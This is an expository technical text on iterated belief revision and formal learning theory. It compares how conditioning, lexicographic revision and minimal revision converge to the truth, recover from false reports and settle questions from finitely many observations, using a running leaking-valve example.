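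Minimal revision can also cycle when the agent learns truths about its own beliefs, a result for which Baccini and colleagues cite work by Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets. Suppose both valves leak, the agent has the order *a*, *b*, *c*, and every morning a well-informed friend says, "You're wrong about which valves leak." On the first morning this rules out *a*, so minimal revision moves *b* to the top. On the second it rules out *b*, so *a* returns to the top. The agent alternates between these two errors forever, even though the friend tells the truth every day. Under lexicographic revision the agent reaches *c*, the true state, on the second morning and needs no further correction.

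### An order with no most plausible world

Some learnable problems require a plausibility order with no most plausible possibility. Suppose a pipeline has a finite number of leaks, and each observation has the form "there are at most *k* leaks". If there are seven, the agent may hear "at most 50", "at most 12" and "at most 80", and will eventually hear "at most 7".

The agent can learn the number by always guessing the largest one still possible, which is the lowest limit so far. A smaller guess might never be corrected. If the agent guesses three and the truth is seven, every limit it hears will also be true of three. For conditioning to work, each number must therefore be less plausible than every larger one, with no most plausible number. The pipeline inspector who always considers more leaks more plausible has this ordering. The first limit leaves finitely many numbers, and from then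 on the inspector believes in the largest one remaining.

No well-founded starting order lets the agent learn the number of leaks in every case. In such an order, some number *k* is among the most plausible at the start. If there are in fact *k* + 1 leaks, every true observation is also true of *k*. Under any rule that satisfies the AGM postulates, the agent believes that the actual world is one of the most plausible worlds that fit the evidence. These always include a world with *k* leaks, so the agent never comes to believe that there are exactly *k* + 1. Baltag and colleagues conclude that no AGM rule is universal if the starting order has to be well-founded.

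This counts against building well-foundedness into the definition of a plausibility order, as Spohn's ranks do. The requirement is less limiting in practice than it looks, because a finite list in descending order is enough if the agent can set any upper limit on the number of leaks in advance, however high.

An agent using minimal revision learns the pipeline problem from the same endless order. Whenever the agent hears a new lowest limit *k*, the most plausible world that fits is the one with *k* leaks. Minimal revision moves that world to the top of the order, and it stays there when the agent hears higher limits.

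### Where minimal revision succeeds

Suppose the plumber returns and reports whether each valve leaks. The agent can now observe "A does not leak", which is true only in *b*, and "B does not leak", which is true only in *a*. This set of observations is *negation-closed*, meaning that it contains the negation of each of its members.

Suppose all three worlds start tied and both valves leak. The report "A leaks" moves *a* and *c* to the top and leaves *b* below them. The report "B leaks" then moves *c* alone to the top, because *c* now ranks above *b*. If only A leaks, the report "B does not leak" moves *a* to the top, and the report "A leaks" leaves it there.

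Baccini and colleagues prove that minimal revision learns every *finitely identifiable* problem in this way. These are the problems where the agent could wait until its observations had excluded every world but one and then name that world. The proof starts with all the worlds tied and has three steps:

1. The true world is among the most plausible at the start and fits every observation. It is therefore always among the most plausible worlds that fit, and it never leaves the top.
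2. Any other world falls below the true one as soon as an observation contradicts it. It can't return, because whenever it fits a later observation, the true world fits too and ranks higher.
3. Because the problem is finitely identifiable, finitely many true observations are enough to contradict all the other worlds. Once these have come in, the true world is alone at the top.

Every negation-closed problem with finitely many worlds is finitely identifiable. Any two worlds differ on some observation, so either that observation or its denial is true in the first and false in the second. Collecting one such observation for each world other than the true one gives a finite set that only the true world fits. Minimal revision can therefore learn all these problems.

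Minimal revision still needs the right starting order. With the plumber's reports, conditioning reaches the truth from all thirteen orders of the three worlds, but minimal revision does so from only eight. The order *a*, *b*, *c* fails just as it did with drips, because in world *c* the plumber never has a denial to report. The order with *b* first and *a* and *c* tied below it also fails. If the agent hears "B leaks" once and then only "A leaks", the first report changes nothing, and the later ones leave *a* and *c* tied forever.

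Baccini and colleagues give a general test for finite problems. For each world A, at least one observation true in A must have A among the most plausible worlds that fit it. If another world B ties with A for that observation, some other observation true in A must have A, but not B, among the most plausible worlds that fit it.

Minimal revision can also learn some problems that are not finitely identifiable. If the agent already knows that A leaks and is watching for drips from B, it can rank *a* above *c* and switch to *c* if B drips. It will end up with the right answer either way, although its evidence will never exclude *c* if B does not leak. Nobody has yet described the full class of problems that minimal revision can learn.

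### Infinitely many worlds

Baltag and colleagues also say, correctly, that minimal revision is not universal for negation-closed problems, but their example does not show this. It has four worlds and three observations. One observation is true in the second and fourth worlds, another in the third and fourth, and the last in all four. As printed, the example is not negation-closed, because it includes none of the observations' negations. Adding them would make it a finite negation-closed problem, which minimal revision can learn, so a counterexample needs infinitely many worlds.

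The endless row of valves is an example. This time at most two valves leak, and an inspector reports exactly once on each valve, in any order, whether it leaks. Minimal revision fails from every starting plausibility order. The argument relies on the rule never changing the relative plausibility of two worlds that both fit the evidence.

1. Suppose no valve leaks. If the agent is to learn this, "none leaks" must be alone at the top after finitely many reports. These reports are also true of "only *j* leaks", for every valve *j* that the inspector has not yet reached, so they haven't changed the order of the two worlds. "None leaks" must therefore have ranked above "only *j* leaks" from the start, for all but finitely many valves. Set those exceptions aside.
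2. Suppose only *j* leaks, and the inspector begins by reporting that valve *i* is sound. "None leaks" fits this report and ranks above "only *j* leaks", so the rule does not move "only *j* leaks" up. But this is the only report that could separate it from "*i* and *j* leak". To reach the truth, the agent must have ranked "only *j* leaks" above "*i* and *j* leak" from the start.
3. Suppose *i* and *j* both leak. The report "*i* leaks" also fits "only *i* leaks", which ranks higher by step 2. The report "*j* leaks" fits "only *j* leaks", which also ranks higher, and reports that other valves are sound fit both of these. No report ever moves the true world up, so the agent never comes to believe it.

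In effect, learning of the second leak makes the agent forget the first, as with the two valves. Conditioning solves this problem. The agent can number the worlds in any way and use the numbering as its order of plausibility. Only finitely many worlds then rank above the true one, and the inspector's reports eventually rule out each of them. Baltag and colleagues show that this method works for every negation-closed problem, with either conditioning or lexicographic revision. A numbering is well-founded, so an agent that can observe denials never needs an order that lacks a most plausible world.

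The same row of valves is a counterexample to a simpler recipe for choosing the starting order. Gierasimczuk and Skafte say that convergence is guaranteed if the agent ranks *s* above *t* whenever every observation true in *s* is also true in *t*, and leaves other pairs unranked. This gives the right order for the pipeline and for the two valves and their drips, where it puts *a* and *b* above *c*. Conditioning can't succeed with an order that reverses any of these rankings, since nothing observed in *s* would exclude *t*. In a finite problem, these rankings are also sufficient, because once every observation true in *s* has come in, the only other worlds left rank below *s*.

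In a negation-closed problem, however, the recipe ranks no world above another. If an observation is false in *s* and true in *t*, its negation is true in *s* and false in *t*, so neither world's observations include all of the other's. This can prevent learning when there are infinitely many worlds. Suppose the inspector finds one sound valve after another. Infinitely many unranked worlds remain at every stage, so the agent never comes to believe that no valve leaks. To learn this, the agent has to add rankings that the recipe leaves out, by numbering the worlds or by using enlarged tell-tales.

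### Pooling what several agents have learned

Gierasimczuk and Skafte also ask whether a group can reach the truth when none of its members receives all the evidence. The agents start with the same order and use the same rule, but each receives its own stream of observations. All the observations are true, and together the streams contain every true observation.

Suppose both valves leak, one agent watches A, the other watches B, and both start with the order *a*, *b*, *c*. After each conditions on what it sees, the first is left with *a* and *c* and believes only A leaks, while the second is left with *b* and *c* and believes only B leaks. Both are wrong, and their beliefs contradict each other. But if they keep just the worlds that neither has deleted, in the original order, only *c* remains, and the group reaches the truth.

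This works in general because the result of conditioning depends only on which observations have come in, not on when they came in or who made them. If each agent deletes worlds separately and the group keeps only the worlds that no agent deleted, the result is the same as if one agent had received all the observations. Gierasimczuk and Skafte use this to prove that a group that pools information this way learns a problem from a given starting order if and only if a single agent that conditions can learn it from that order.

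Lexicographic revision deletes no worlds, so the agents have to combine their orders instead, and the obvious ways to do so fail. After the drips, the agent at A has the order *a*, *c*, *b* and the agent at B has *b*, *c*, *a*. They disagree about every pair, so a group that keeps only their shared rankings has no view about which valves leak. Majority voting can be worse. If a second agent joins the one at A, two of the three have the order *a*, *c*, *b*, and the group concludes that only A leaks, although one member has seen B drip. There is no special reason to trust the majority here, since it may have received less of the evidence.

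Gierasimczuk and Skafte propose a *descendant merge*, which compares each agent's order with the one they all started from. If any agent has reversed a ranking, the group adopts the reversal. If the original order left a pair unranked, the group ranks it only if some agent now does and no other agent ranks it the opposite way. Suppose the agents start with *a* and *b* unranked against each other and both above *c*. A drip from A leads the first agent to put *c* above *b*, and a drip from B leads the second to put *c* above *a*. The group adopts both changes and concludes that both valves leak.

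They conjecture that this merge lets groups that use lexicographic revision learn every learnable problem, and leave the proof for later work. But they assume that the agents start from the recipe that ranks worlds by their true observations, so the conjecture fails for the inspector with the endless row of valves. Whenever the inspector has found only sound valves, each agent's order still leaves infinitely many worlds at the top, and merging the orders can't separate them. The agents would need at least a different starting order for such problems.

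## False observations and their correction

The results so far assume that every observation is true. Suppose now that the plumber has an unreliable gauge and can also report "A does not leak" and "B does not leak". Only B leaks, so *b* is the true world. The agent starts with the plausibility order *a* (only A leaks), *b*, *c* (both leak). It first hears *p* ("A leaks"), which is false, then *q* ("B leaks"), then not-*p* ("A does not leak").

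| Reports so far | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| *p* | *a*, *c* | *a*, *c*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| *p*, *q* | *c* | *c*, *b*, *a* | *b*, *a*, *c* |
| *p*, *q*, not-*p* | no worlds left | *b*, *c*, *a* | *b*, *a*, *c* |

Conditioning deletes the true world at the first report, which is false, and the third report deletes the only world left. With lexicographic revision, the agent believes after two reports that both valves leak, but it reaches the truth after the third. Minimal revision also reaches the truth, though partly by luck, because the false report agreed with what the agent already believed and so changed nothing.

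### Fair streams

An agent can't recover from a false report that nobody ever corrects, unless it has some other reason to doubt it. Baltag and colleagues therefore limit the errors. They assume a negation-closed set of observations, and call a stream *fair* for a world if it meets three conditions:

1. Every observation that is true in the world eventually appears.
2. Only finitely many observations in the stream are false.
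3. Each false observation is followed, at some later stage, by its denial.

The third condition is needed because the first would allow the denial to come before the error. Suppose only B leaks, and the agent hears not-*p*, then *p*, and *q* from then on. If it starts with the order *a*, *b*, *c*, lexicographic revision leaves it believing forever that both valves leak.

The agent doesn't know how many reports will be false, or which ones. Any finite series of reports could begin a fair stream for any world, since the corrections may come later, so no report justifies deleting a world permanently. Conditioning does delete worlds permanently, so a single false report removes the true one. Baccini and colleagues point out that no starting order can prevent this.

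### Why a denial cancels the error

Lexicographic revision recovers because a denial completely undoes the report it denies. For any starting state $M$ and any sequence of observations $\sigma$,

$$R(M,\; p * \sigma * \neg p) \;=\; R(M,\; \sigma * \neg p).$$

Revising by *p*, then by anything, then by not-*p* gives the same order as skipping the first revision. In the example, revising the order *a*, *b*, *c* by *q* alone gives *b*, *c*, *a*, and then revising by not-*p* doesn't change it, which matches the last row of the table.

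The proof uses the dictionary description of the rule, in which the agent compares two worlds by the latest observation that is true in only one of them. If *p* is true in only one of the two worlds, then not-*p* is true only in the other, and not-*p* comes later. If *p* is true in both or in neither, it doesn't distinguish them. The first *p* therefore never decides a comparison, and leaving it out makes no difference. Baltag and colleagues prove the same thing by treating each revision as sorting worlds into ranked groups. The extra groups that the first *p* creates are all empty once not-*p* has come in.

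Lexicographic revision can therefore learn from fair streams, because it is universal on true data and the errors eventually make no difference to the agent's order. Once the agent has heard the denial of the last error, deleting the errors one at a time leaves its order unchanged. The remaining observations are all true, and every true observation still appears eventually. From that stage on, the agent has the same order as if it had never heard an error.

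Lexicographic revision is provably universal on fair streams for negation-closed problems, even if only well-founded starting orders are allowed. Baccini and colleagues add that the same starting orders work as for true observations. For the three valve worlds, with both denials observable, all thirteen orders work.

The proof of the identity also holds when *p* is true, so the latest report about valve A cancels every earlier one, true or false, however many there were. An agent that hears "A leaks" a hundred times and then "A does not leak" once ends up in the same state as if it had never heard the first hundred reports.

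### Minimal revision with four worlds

Minimal revision has no such identity. Suppose the floor is dry, so the agent must also consider world *d*, in which neither valve leaks. All four worlds start out tied, and from this starting order minimal revision reaches the truth if every report is true. This time only A leaks. The agent hears *q* (false), not-*p* (false), *p*, and then not-*q* forever.

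| Latest report | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four tied | all four tied |
| *q* | *b* and *c* tied, then *a* and *d* tied | *b* and *c* tied, then *a* and *d* tied |
| not-*p* | *b*, *d*, *c*, *a* | *b*, *c*, then *a* and *d* tied |
| *p* | *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* | *c*, *b*, then *a* and *d* tied |
| not-*q*, for ever | *a*, *d*, *c*, *b* | *a* and *d* tied, then *c*, *b* |

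From the first not-*q* onwards, an agent using minimal revision has no view about whether A leaks, although the last report it heard about A was true. When that report arrived, the earlier error about B had made *c* the most plausible world in which A leaks. Minimal revision moved only *c*, so the report did not separate *a* from *d*.

A different starting order would not help, because minimal revision can learn this problem, even from true reports, only if it starts from the four-way tie. Each report is true in exactly two of the four worlds. A world at the bottom of the order is guaranteed to reach the top alone only if it ties with both worlds that share a report with it. Those worlds are then at the bottom too, and the same argument applies to them, so all four must tie. Baccini and colleagues conclude that minimal revision, which learns every finite negation-closed problem from true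 observations, does not learn every such problem from fair streams.

### Corrections that reach somebody else

Gierasimczuk and Skafte call fair streams "self-correcting", but they show that lexicographic revision can lead a group to a false conclusion when one agent hears the error and another hears the correction. Suppose only A leaks and two agents start with the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*. The first hears "B leaks", which is false, and then "A leaks". The second hears "A leaks" and then "B does not leak". The first ends with *c*, *a*, *b* and the second with *a*, *c*, *b*. The descendant merge adopts every reversal that either agent has made, so it ranks *c* first, and the group concludes that both valves leak.

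Gierasimczuk and Skafte suggest giving priority to the agents with the later reports. As printed, their formula counts an agent's rankings only where they differ from the starting order. The second agent's correction has no effect here, because it supports a ranking already in the starting order. Counting the agent's whole order would fix this case, but if that order has no ties, the last agent would overrule all the others on everything. It seems safer for the agents to pool their dated reports rather than their orders. Sorted by date, the reports form a single fair stream, which lexicographic revision can handle.

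### Should the agent believe every observation?

All three rules satisfy the success postulate, which requires the agent to believe whatever it has just observed, as long as some worlds remain after conditioning. Friedman and Halpern (1996), in *Belief Revision*, object that agents often shouldn't trust their observations this much. In their example, a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One trial would probably not change the scientist's mind, though several might.

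They complain more broadly that authors propose postulates without saying what an observation is. If the agent *knows* that its observations are true, the success postulate is unobjectionable. But then the agent can never observe *p* and later not-*p*, so the dispute over how to revise by contradictory evidence disappears. If the agent merely *believes* its observations, it has to weigh each new one against its earlier beliefs and may reject it. Lexicographic revision fits neither case well, because it allows observations to contradict one another, so they can't all be knowledge, yet it always gives the newest one priority.

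One defence, which Friedman and Halpern attribute to Gärdenfors, is that an agent revises by *p* only once it has decided to accept *p*. Delgrande, in *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence*, describes this assumption as a way around the uncertainty of most information about the world. The assumption makes the success postulate true almost by definition. But the theory then doesn't cover the decision to accept *p*, which depends on what the agent already believes, as the Pisa example shows.

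A better reply is to change what counts as the observation. In a footnote to the journal version, Friedman and Halpern note that their framework can handle an unreliable sensor if the agent treats the *reading* as the observation. The agent then revises by "the plumber reported that A leaks", which is true even if A is sound. The success postulate is harmless here, since it requires the agent to believe only that the plumber made the report. Such observations also do not contradict each other, because the plumber can report *p* on Monday and not-*p* on Wednesday. The agent can therefore go back to conditioning, provided it has some opinion about how likely false reports are.

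### Conditioning on the report

Bayesian updating gives the same answer. Suppose each report is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the plumber's choice of which valve to report on doesn't depend on which valves leak. The agent multiplies the probability of each world by 0.9 for every report that is true in that world and by 0.1 for every report that is false, then rescales.

| World | At the start | After "*p*" | After "*q*" | After "not-*p*" |
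|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: only A leaks | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| *b*: only B leaks | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| *c*: both leak | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

After each report, the most probable world is the one that lexicographic revision ranks first, but this agreement depends on the order of the reports. In every world, one of "*p*" and "not-*p*" is true and the other is false, so together the two reports multiply every world's probability by the same factor, 0.09, and cancel out. The agent ends with the same probabilities as if it had received only "*q*", regardless of the order of "*p*" and "not-*p*". Under lexicographic revision, swapping these two reports changes the top-ranked world from *b* to *c*.

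Friedman and Halpern had no proposal of their own in 1996 for observations that are merely believed. Two years later, Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, supplied one by doing the same calculation with Spohn's ranks. Besides the rank $\kappa(w)$ of each world $w$, the calculation needs a rank $\kappa(\text{report} \mid w)$ for how surprising each report would be in that world. The new rank is

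$$\kappa_{\text{new}}(w) = \kappa(w) + \kappa(\text{report} \mid w) - m,$$

where $m$ is whatever number brings the best world back to 0. Let *a*, *b* and *c* start at 0, 1 and 2, and let a false report have rank 2 and a true one rank 0. The ranks become 0, 3, 2 after "*p*", then 0, 1, 0 after "*q*", and 1, 0, 1 after "not-*p*". After "*q*", *a* and *c* tie, so the agent has just heard that B leaks and still has no view about it. A second "*q*" at that point would have convinced it.

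Boutilier and colleagues show when this sort of persuasion must succeed. If a report of *p* is always less surprising in worlds where *p* is true than in worlds where it is false, one report is enough to persuade an agent who did not already believe *p* to be false. An agent who did will be persuaded after enough repetitions, unless the evidence has ruled *p* out. If false reports are impossible, persuasion always succeeds.

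A weaker condition, that true reports are less surprising than false ones within each world, is not enough. In a salary survey, people who earn $100,000 might usually leave the question blank, while some who earn $90,000 round up. Each answer of "$100,000" is then evidence for $90,000, and repeating the question further misleads anyone who takes the answers at face value.

### When the latest report should win

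In a world that doesn't change, the date of a report doesn't affect whether it is true. Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, give the example of someone who comes home to three messages from friends about the same party, where the order of the messages is irrelevant. Historians may even prefer older reports, because they are closer to the event. Delgrande and colleagues therefore assign each report a degree of reliability and give priority to the more reliable ones. Giving priority to the latest report is the special case in which each report is more reliable than the one before. Schwind and Konieczny, in *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision*, similarly study rules whose results don't depend on the order of the reports.

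Lexicographic revision and the Bayesian calculation can each fail forever where the other succeeds, depending on where the errors come from. Suppose only B leaks, and the agent hears "A leaks" twice, "A does not leak" once, and then "B leaks" forever. This is a fair stream, so lexicographic revision reaches the truth. But an agent that assumes independent reports with a 10% error rate has two reports for a leak at A and one against, so it will always consider *c* six times as probable as *b*.

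Suppose the plumber keeps making independent errors in 10% of reports. The errors never stop, so the stream is not fair. With lexicographic revision, each new error changes the agent's beliefs, even after thousands of reports. The Bayesian agent does better because true reports about each valve outnumber false ones by a growing margin.

So lexicographic revision suits an agent whose later reports correct earlier ones, as when the plumber rechecks doubtful readings with a better gauge. The Bayesian calculation as it stands suits repeated readings of equal quality, but it can also allow for corrections if the agent knows about them. If the final "A does not leak" comes from a gauge that is wrong only 1% of the time, the probability of *b* rises to 0.93 instead of 0.54.

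Often the agent doesn't know the error rate or whether later reports are better, but does know who made each report. *Who's the Expert?* (2022) uses this information in a hospital example. A fully reliable source reports that a condition is present in one case. Dr A and Dr B disagree about a second case, and Dr A then denies that the condition is present in the first case. The agent can conclude that Dr A is not an expert on the condition. If it trusts sources until it finds them to be wrong, it will believe Dr B about the second case, no matter which doctor spoke last.

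## What finitely many observations can settle

The convergence results so far concern infinite streams of observations, but an agent only ever has finitely many. Take again the agent that conditions on true observations of drips and starts with the order *a* (only A leaks), *b* (only B leaks), *c* (both leak). In world *a*, it is right from the start but never has proof, because its evidence never excludes *c*. In world *c*, it starts out wrong, but its evidence excludes every other world once both valves have dripped.

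### Definite tell-tales

*Finite identification* is stricter than identification in the limit. A method finitely identifies a world if, on every sound and complete stream for that world, it names the world after finitely many observations. The method may name a world only once, so it can't correct a wrong guess later.

Baccini and colleagues adapt a test for this that Mukouchi published in 1992. As before, $O_s$ is the set of observations that are true in world *s*. A *definite finite tell-tale* for *s* is a finite set $D_s$ of observations from $O_s$ such that, for any world *t*,

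$$D_s \subseteq O_t \quad \text{only if} \quad t = s.$$

An ordinary tell-tale may leave rival worlds standing, provided that some later observation would expose them. A definite tell-tale leaves none. For the valves, the two compare as follows:

| World | Ordinary tell-tale, drips only | Definite tell-tale, drips only | Definite tell-tale, with the plumber's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: only A leaks | the empty set | none exists | "B does not leak" |
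| *b*: only B leaks | the empty set | none exists | "A does not leak" |
| *c*: both leak | *p* and *q* | *p* and *q* | *p* and *q* |

In world *a*, the agent cannot rule out *c*, however often it observes *p* ("A leaks"). In *c*, it will also observe *q* ("B leaks"), and *c* is the only world consistent with both observations.

A problem is finitely identifiable if and only if every world in it has a definite tell-tale. If every world has one, a method can name a world as soon as all the observations in its tell-tale have appeared. Conversely, suppose a method that finitely identifies the problem names *s* after a finite sequence of observations. If another world *t* also fitted the sequence, a stream for *t* could begin with it, and the method would wrongly name *s*. So only *s* fits the sequence, and its observations are a definite tell-tale for *s*.

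Denials guarantee definite tell-tales only if the list of worlds is finite. Take the endless row of valves of which at most two leak, with an inspector reporting on each. Two leaks settle the matter once the inspector has found them, but "no valve leaks" never becomes certain, since any finite number of reports leaves valves unchecked. An infinite list is not always an obstacle, though. Suppose exactly one joint in an endless pipe leaks, and a leak at joint *i* sets off sensors *i* and *i* + 1. Two neighbouring sensors then settle which joint it is. (This is an example from Baccini and colleagues with pipes added.)

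Evidence can also settle part of a question and leave the rest open. After one drip from A, the agent knows that A leaks, because A leaks in both remaining worlds. In general, the agent can come to know a proposition in a given world if some finite set of observations true there fits only worlds where the proposition is true. If the agent can observe only drips, "A leaks" meets this condition whenever it is true, but "B does not leak" never meets it.

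### Why convergence gives no stopping time

Identification in the limit guarantees that the method eventually becomes correct and stays correct, but how many observations this takes depends on the stream. For any number of observations fixed in advance, there is a stream for *c* on which B has not yet dripped and the agent is still wrong.

Letting the data decide when to stop doesn't help. Suppose a rule stops in world *a* after *n* drips from A and outputs that B is sound. A stream for *c* can begin with the same *n* drips, so the rule would stop there too, with a false answer. A stopping rule that never gives a false answer can therefore never stop in world *a*. Gierasimczuk (2010) adds in *Knowing One's Limits* that the moment of convergence can be uncomputable as well as unknown.

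A method that converges can also give any answers before it does. For example, a method could answer "both leak" for the first million observations, whatever they are, and from then on give the answer that conditioning on the whole record would give. It would identify exactly the same worlds in the limit as conditioning does. So a method's convergence is no reason to trust its answer on the tenth day or the thousandth.

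A finite list of worlds at least limits how often the agent changes its mind. An agent that conditions changes its beliefs only when it deletes one of its most plausible worlds, so with three worlds it changes them at most twice. But it may not know whether it has already changed its mind for the last time. In a finitely identifiable problem it will eventually know, though it can't tell beforehand how long that will take.

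### The cost of finding the smallest conclusive set

A teacher who chooses what to show an agent may want to find small definite tell-tales, while an agent that waits for whatever comes in has no need to. Gierasimczuk and de Jongh (2013), in *On the Complexity of Conclusive Update*, ask how hard such tell-tales are to find. They distinguish a *minimal* definite tell-tale, which stops being one if any observation is removed, from one of *minimal size*, which has the fewest observations possible.

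An example adapted from Gierasimczuk's dissertation, with lights and faults in place of numbers and sets, shows the difference. A machine has one of four faults, each of which turns on some of six warning lights. Fault 1 turns on lights 1, 3 and 4; fault 2 turns on 2, 4 and 5; fault 3 turns on 1, 3 and 5; and fault 4 turns on 4 and 6. A light that is off may still come on, so only lit ones count as evidence.

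| Light seen | Faults it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 |
| 2 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 and 4 |
| 6 | 1, 2 and 3 |

To find a minimal set for fault 2, the teacher starts with all of that fault's lights and tries to drop them one at a time. It can drop light 2, because lights 4 and 5 together still rule out every other fault. It can't then drop either 4 or 5, so the procedure ends with {4, 5}, even though light 2 alone would have been enough. The procedure is fast even for large problems, since the number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of observations.

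To be sure of finding the smallest set, the teacher might have to try every combination, and with 30 observations there are over a billion. Gierasimczuk and de Jongh prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The teacher's task is the well-known *set cover* problem. Each observation covers the worlds it rules out, and the teacher has to cover all the rivals with as few observations as possible.

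A nearly smallest set is much easier to find. *Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, describes a greedy method for set cover. At each step, the teacher picks the observation that rules out the most remaining rivals. If the smallest set has $k$ observations and there are $m$ rivals, each pick removes at least $1/k$ of the remaining rivals, so about $k \ln m$ picks are enough. With 999 rivals and a smallest set of three, the greedy method never needs more than 21 picks. For fault 2, it finds light 2 on its first pick.

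Recognising the earliest moment of certainty can be harder still. If the list of worlds is finite, the agent only has to check whether one is left. For some infinite lists, a computer program can always reach certainty, but no program can always reach it as soon as the evidence allows. In Gierasimczuk's construction, each world has two characteristic observations that together identify it as the true one. Sometimes one of them is enough because it is true in no other world, but no program can tell in every case whether one is enough. A program that waits for both is never wrong, but it sometimes waits longer than necessary. Conditioning as defined so far always reaches certainty as early as possible, but only because the definition lets the agent delete infinitely many worlds in one step.

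### What random examples add

If examples come at random, the decisive one is unlikely to take long to appear, so the agent can say something definite after a fixed number of examples.

Suppose a valve leaks only at certain combinations of pressure and temperature, and the agent has 1,000 hypotheses about which combinations those are. Each example consists of one combination, drawn at random and independently from the same source, and a reliable report of whether the valve leaked. One hypothesis is exactly right, and the agent deletes each hypothesis that an example refutes. The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it is wrong about a new example drawn the same way.

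Call a hypothesis bad if its error is above $\varepsilon$. The bound then takes four steps:

1. A bad hypothesis fits one random example with probability below $1 - \varepsilon$.
2. Because the draws are independent, it fits $m$ examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$.
3. The probability that *some* bad hypothesis survives is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of surviving. With $N$ hypotheses on the list, that is at most $N(1-\varepsilon)^m$.
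4. Since $1-\varepsilon \le e^{-\varepsilon}$, this is at most $N e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which is no more than $\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $N = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is (6.91 + 3.00) / 0.1, or just over 99. So after 100 examples, with a probability of at least 95%, every hypothesis left has an error of at most 10%. (Step 4 gives a little away. From step 3, the risk of a bad survivor is below 2.7%.)

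The number of hypotheses has little effect on how many examples are needed, because the bound grows only with its logarithm. With a million hypotheses, 169 examples are enough. Halving the permitted error has a larger effect, doubling the requirement from about 100 to 199. The agent's plausibility order doesn't matter, because the bound covers every surviving hypothesis, including whichever one the agent believes.

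Finitely many observations can rule out bad hypotheses largely because the observations are independent. Suppose instead that the agent draws one combination and then sees it a hundred times. Two hypotheses that are wrong on opposite halves of the cases each have an error of 50%, but the repeated example refutes only one of them, so the other is certain to survive.

If the draws are independent but the source changes from day to day, the same argument still bounds a hypothesis's average error over the days observed. The assumption of a fixed source extends that bound to the next example. Without it, an agent that collected all its examples in winter has no guarantee about its error in summer.

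The assumption that one hypothesis is exactly right guarantees that at least one hypothesis survives, but the four steps don't use it. If the best hypothesis has an error of 1%, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 examples without a mistake, and the agent may end up with an empty list. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes the usual remedy, which is to ask for an error not much larger than that of the best hypothesis on the list, instead of a small error. The agent then has to tolerate some wrong answers rather than delete a hypothesis after its first mistake.

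The bound needs two allowances. The 5% covers bad luck, since a random sample may just repeat the same uninformative example. The 10% covers fine details that a finite sample is likely to miss. The bound therefore guarantees less than finite identification. If valve B drips in more than 10% of hours, independently from hour to hour, the chance of 29 hours without a drip is below 5%. After watching for 29 dry hours, an agent has good evidence against a leak that frequent, but it would almost certainly have missed a leak that drips once a year.

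The bound needs a finite list fixed in advance, but *Occam's Razor* extends it to longer lists by counting short descriptions. Fewer than 2.1 million hypotheses can be written in 20 bits or less, so 176 examples are enough for all of them. This gives a reason to prefer short hypotheses without assuming the world is simple, because there are so few of them that any bad one is unlikely to fit the data by luck. A hypothesis as long as the data could store the data, so its fit would be no evidence that it predicts anything.

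Random draws also speed up the search for a single right answer. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026) studies learners that receive random strings and have to pick a language from a list. If a learner accepts a language only after seeing one of that language's tell-tales, its error rate falls almost exponentially with the number of strings, provided the source can produce a whole tell-tale for some best-fitting language. It isn't enough that every language on the list has a tell-tale, because some strings in a tell-tale may have probability 0. In the valve example, if both valves leak and each drip is equally likely to come from either, the chance that ten drips all come from one valve is about 0.2%. If B leaks but never drips, no number of drips from A will show that B leaks.

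### Random trials of the three rules

*Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, by Papadamos and Gierasimczuk, uses computer simulations to test how often the rules succeed on short streams when nobody has chosen a suitable starting order. Each series had 200 random cases with about five worlds and twelve possible observations. In each case, the program picked a true world, drew a random plausibility order, and supplied a sequence of true observations slightly longer than the list of possible ones. A rule succeeded if its final conjecture was the true world. Conditioning succeeded in 94–98% of cases, lexicographic revision in 97–99%, and minimal revision in 77–82%.

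The first two rules always have the same most plausible worlds when the observations are true, so they should have scored the same on the same cases. The gap between them must come from the program, from how it counted successes, or from comparing different sets of cases. If the sets differed, chance would be enough to explain the gap, since the success rate in a series of 200 typically varies by a point or two. Minimal revision's deficit is far too large to be due to chance.

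When every observation is true, minimal revision falls behind conditioning only if the starting order ranks some worlds above others, as random orders usually do. If all the worlds start tied, its top-ranked worlds are exactly those that fit all the evidence, so it makes the same conjectures as conditioning.

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk attribute the failures of conditioning and lexicographic revision to random problems that no method could identify. A rough calculation suggests another cause. Suppose each observation is true in each world with probability one half. With a finite list of observations, a problem is unlearnable only if two worlds make exactly the same observations true, which would happen in about one case in 400. Much more often, a rival world fits everything observable in the true one, as *c* does for *a*. If that rival also starts out at least as plausible as the true world,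 conditioning fails. This should happen in roughly 6% of cases, close to the failure rates in the simulations.

By the same calculation, the full evidence excludes every rival in about 89% of cases, and conditioning then succeeds from any starting order. Most of these random cases are therefore easy. The valve problem with drips alone is harder, since two of its three worlds have no definite tell-tale. The success rates depend heavily on such features. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk found that the rules were less successful with more worlds and more successful with more observations. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to problems with a different structure, and the simulations don't cover infinite lists.

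### Biased agents and a shrinking budget

The same simulations included three biased versions of each rule. Under *confirmation bias*, the agent ignores evidence against certain propositions until it has appeared several times. If both valves leak but B drips only once, the agent may never take that drip into account. The bias only delays the agent if every true observation recurs forever.

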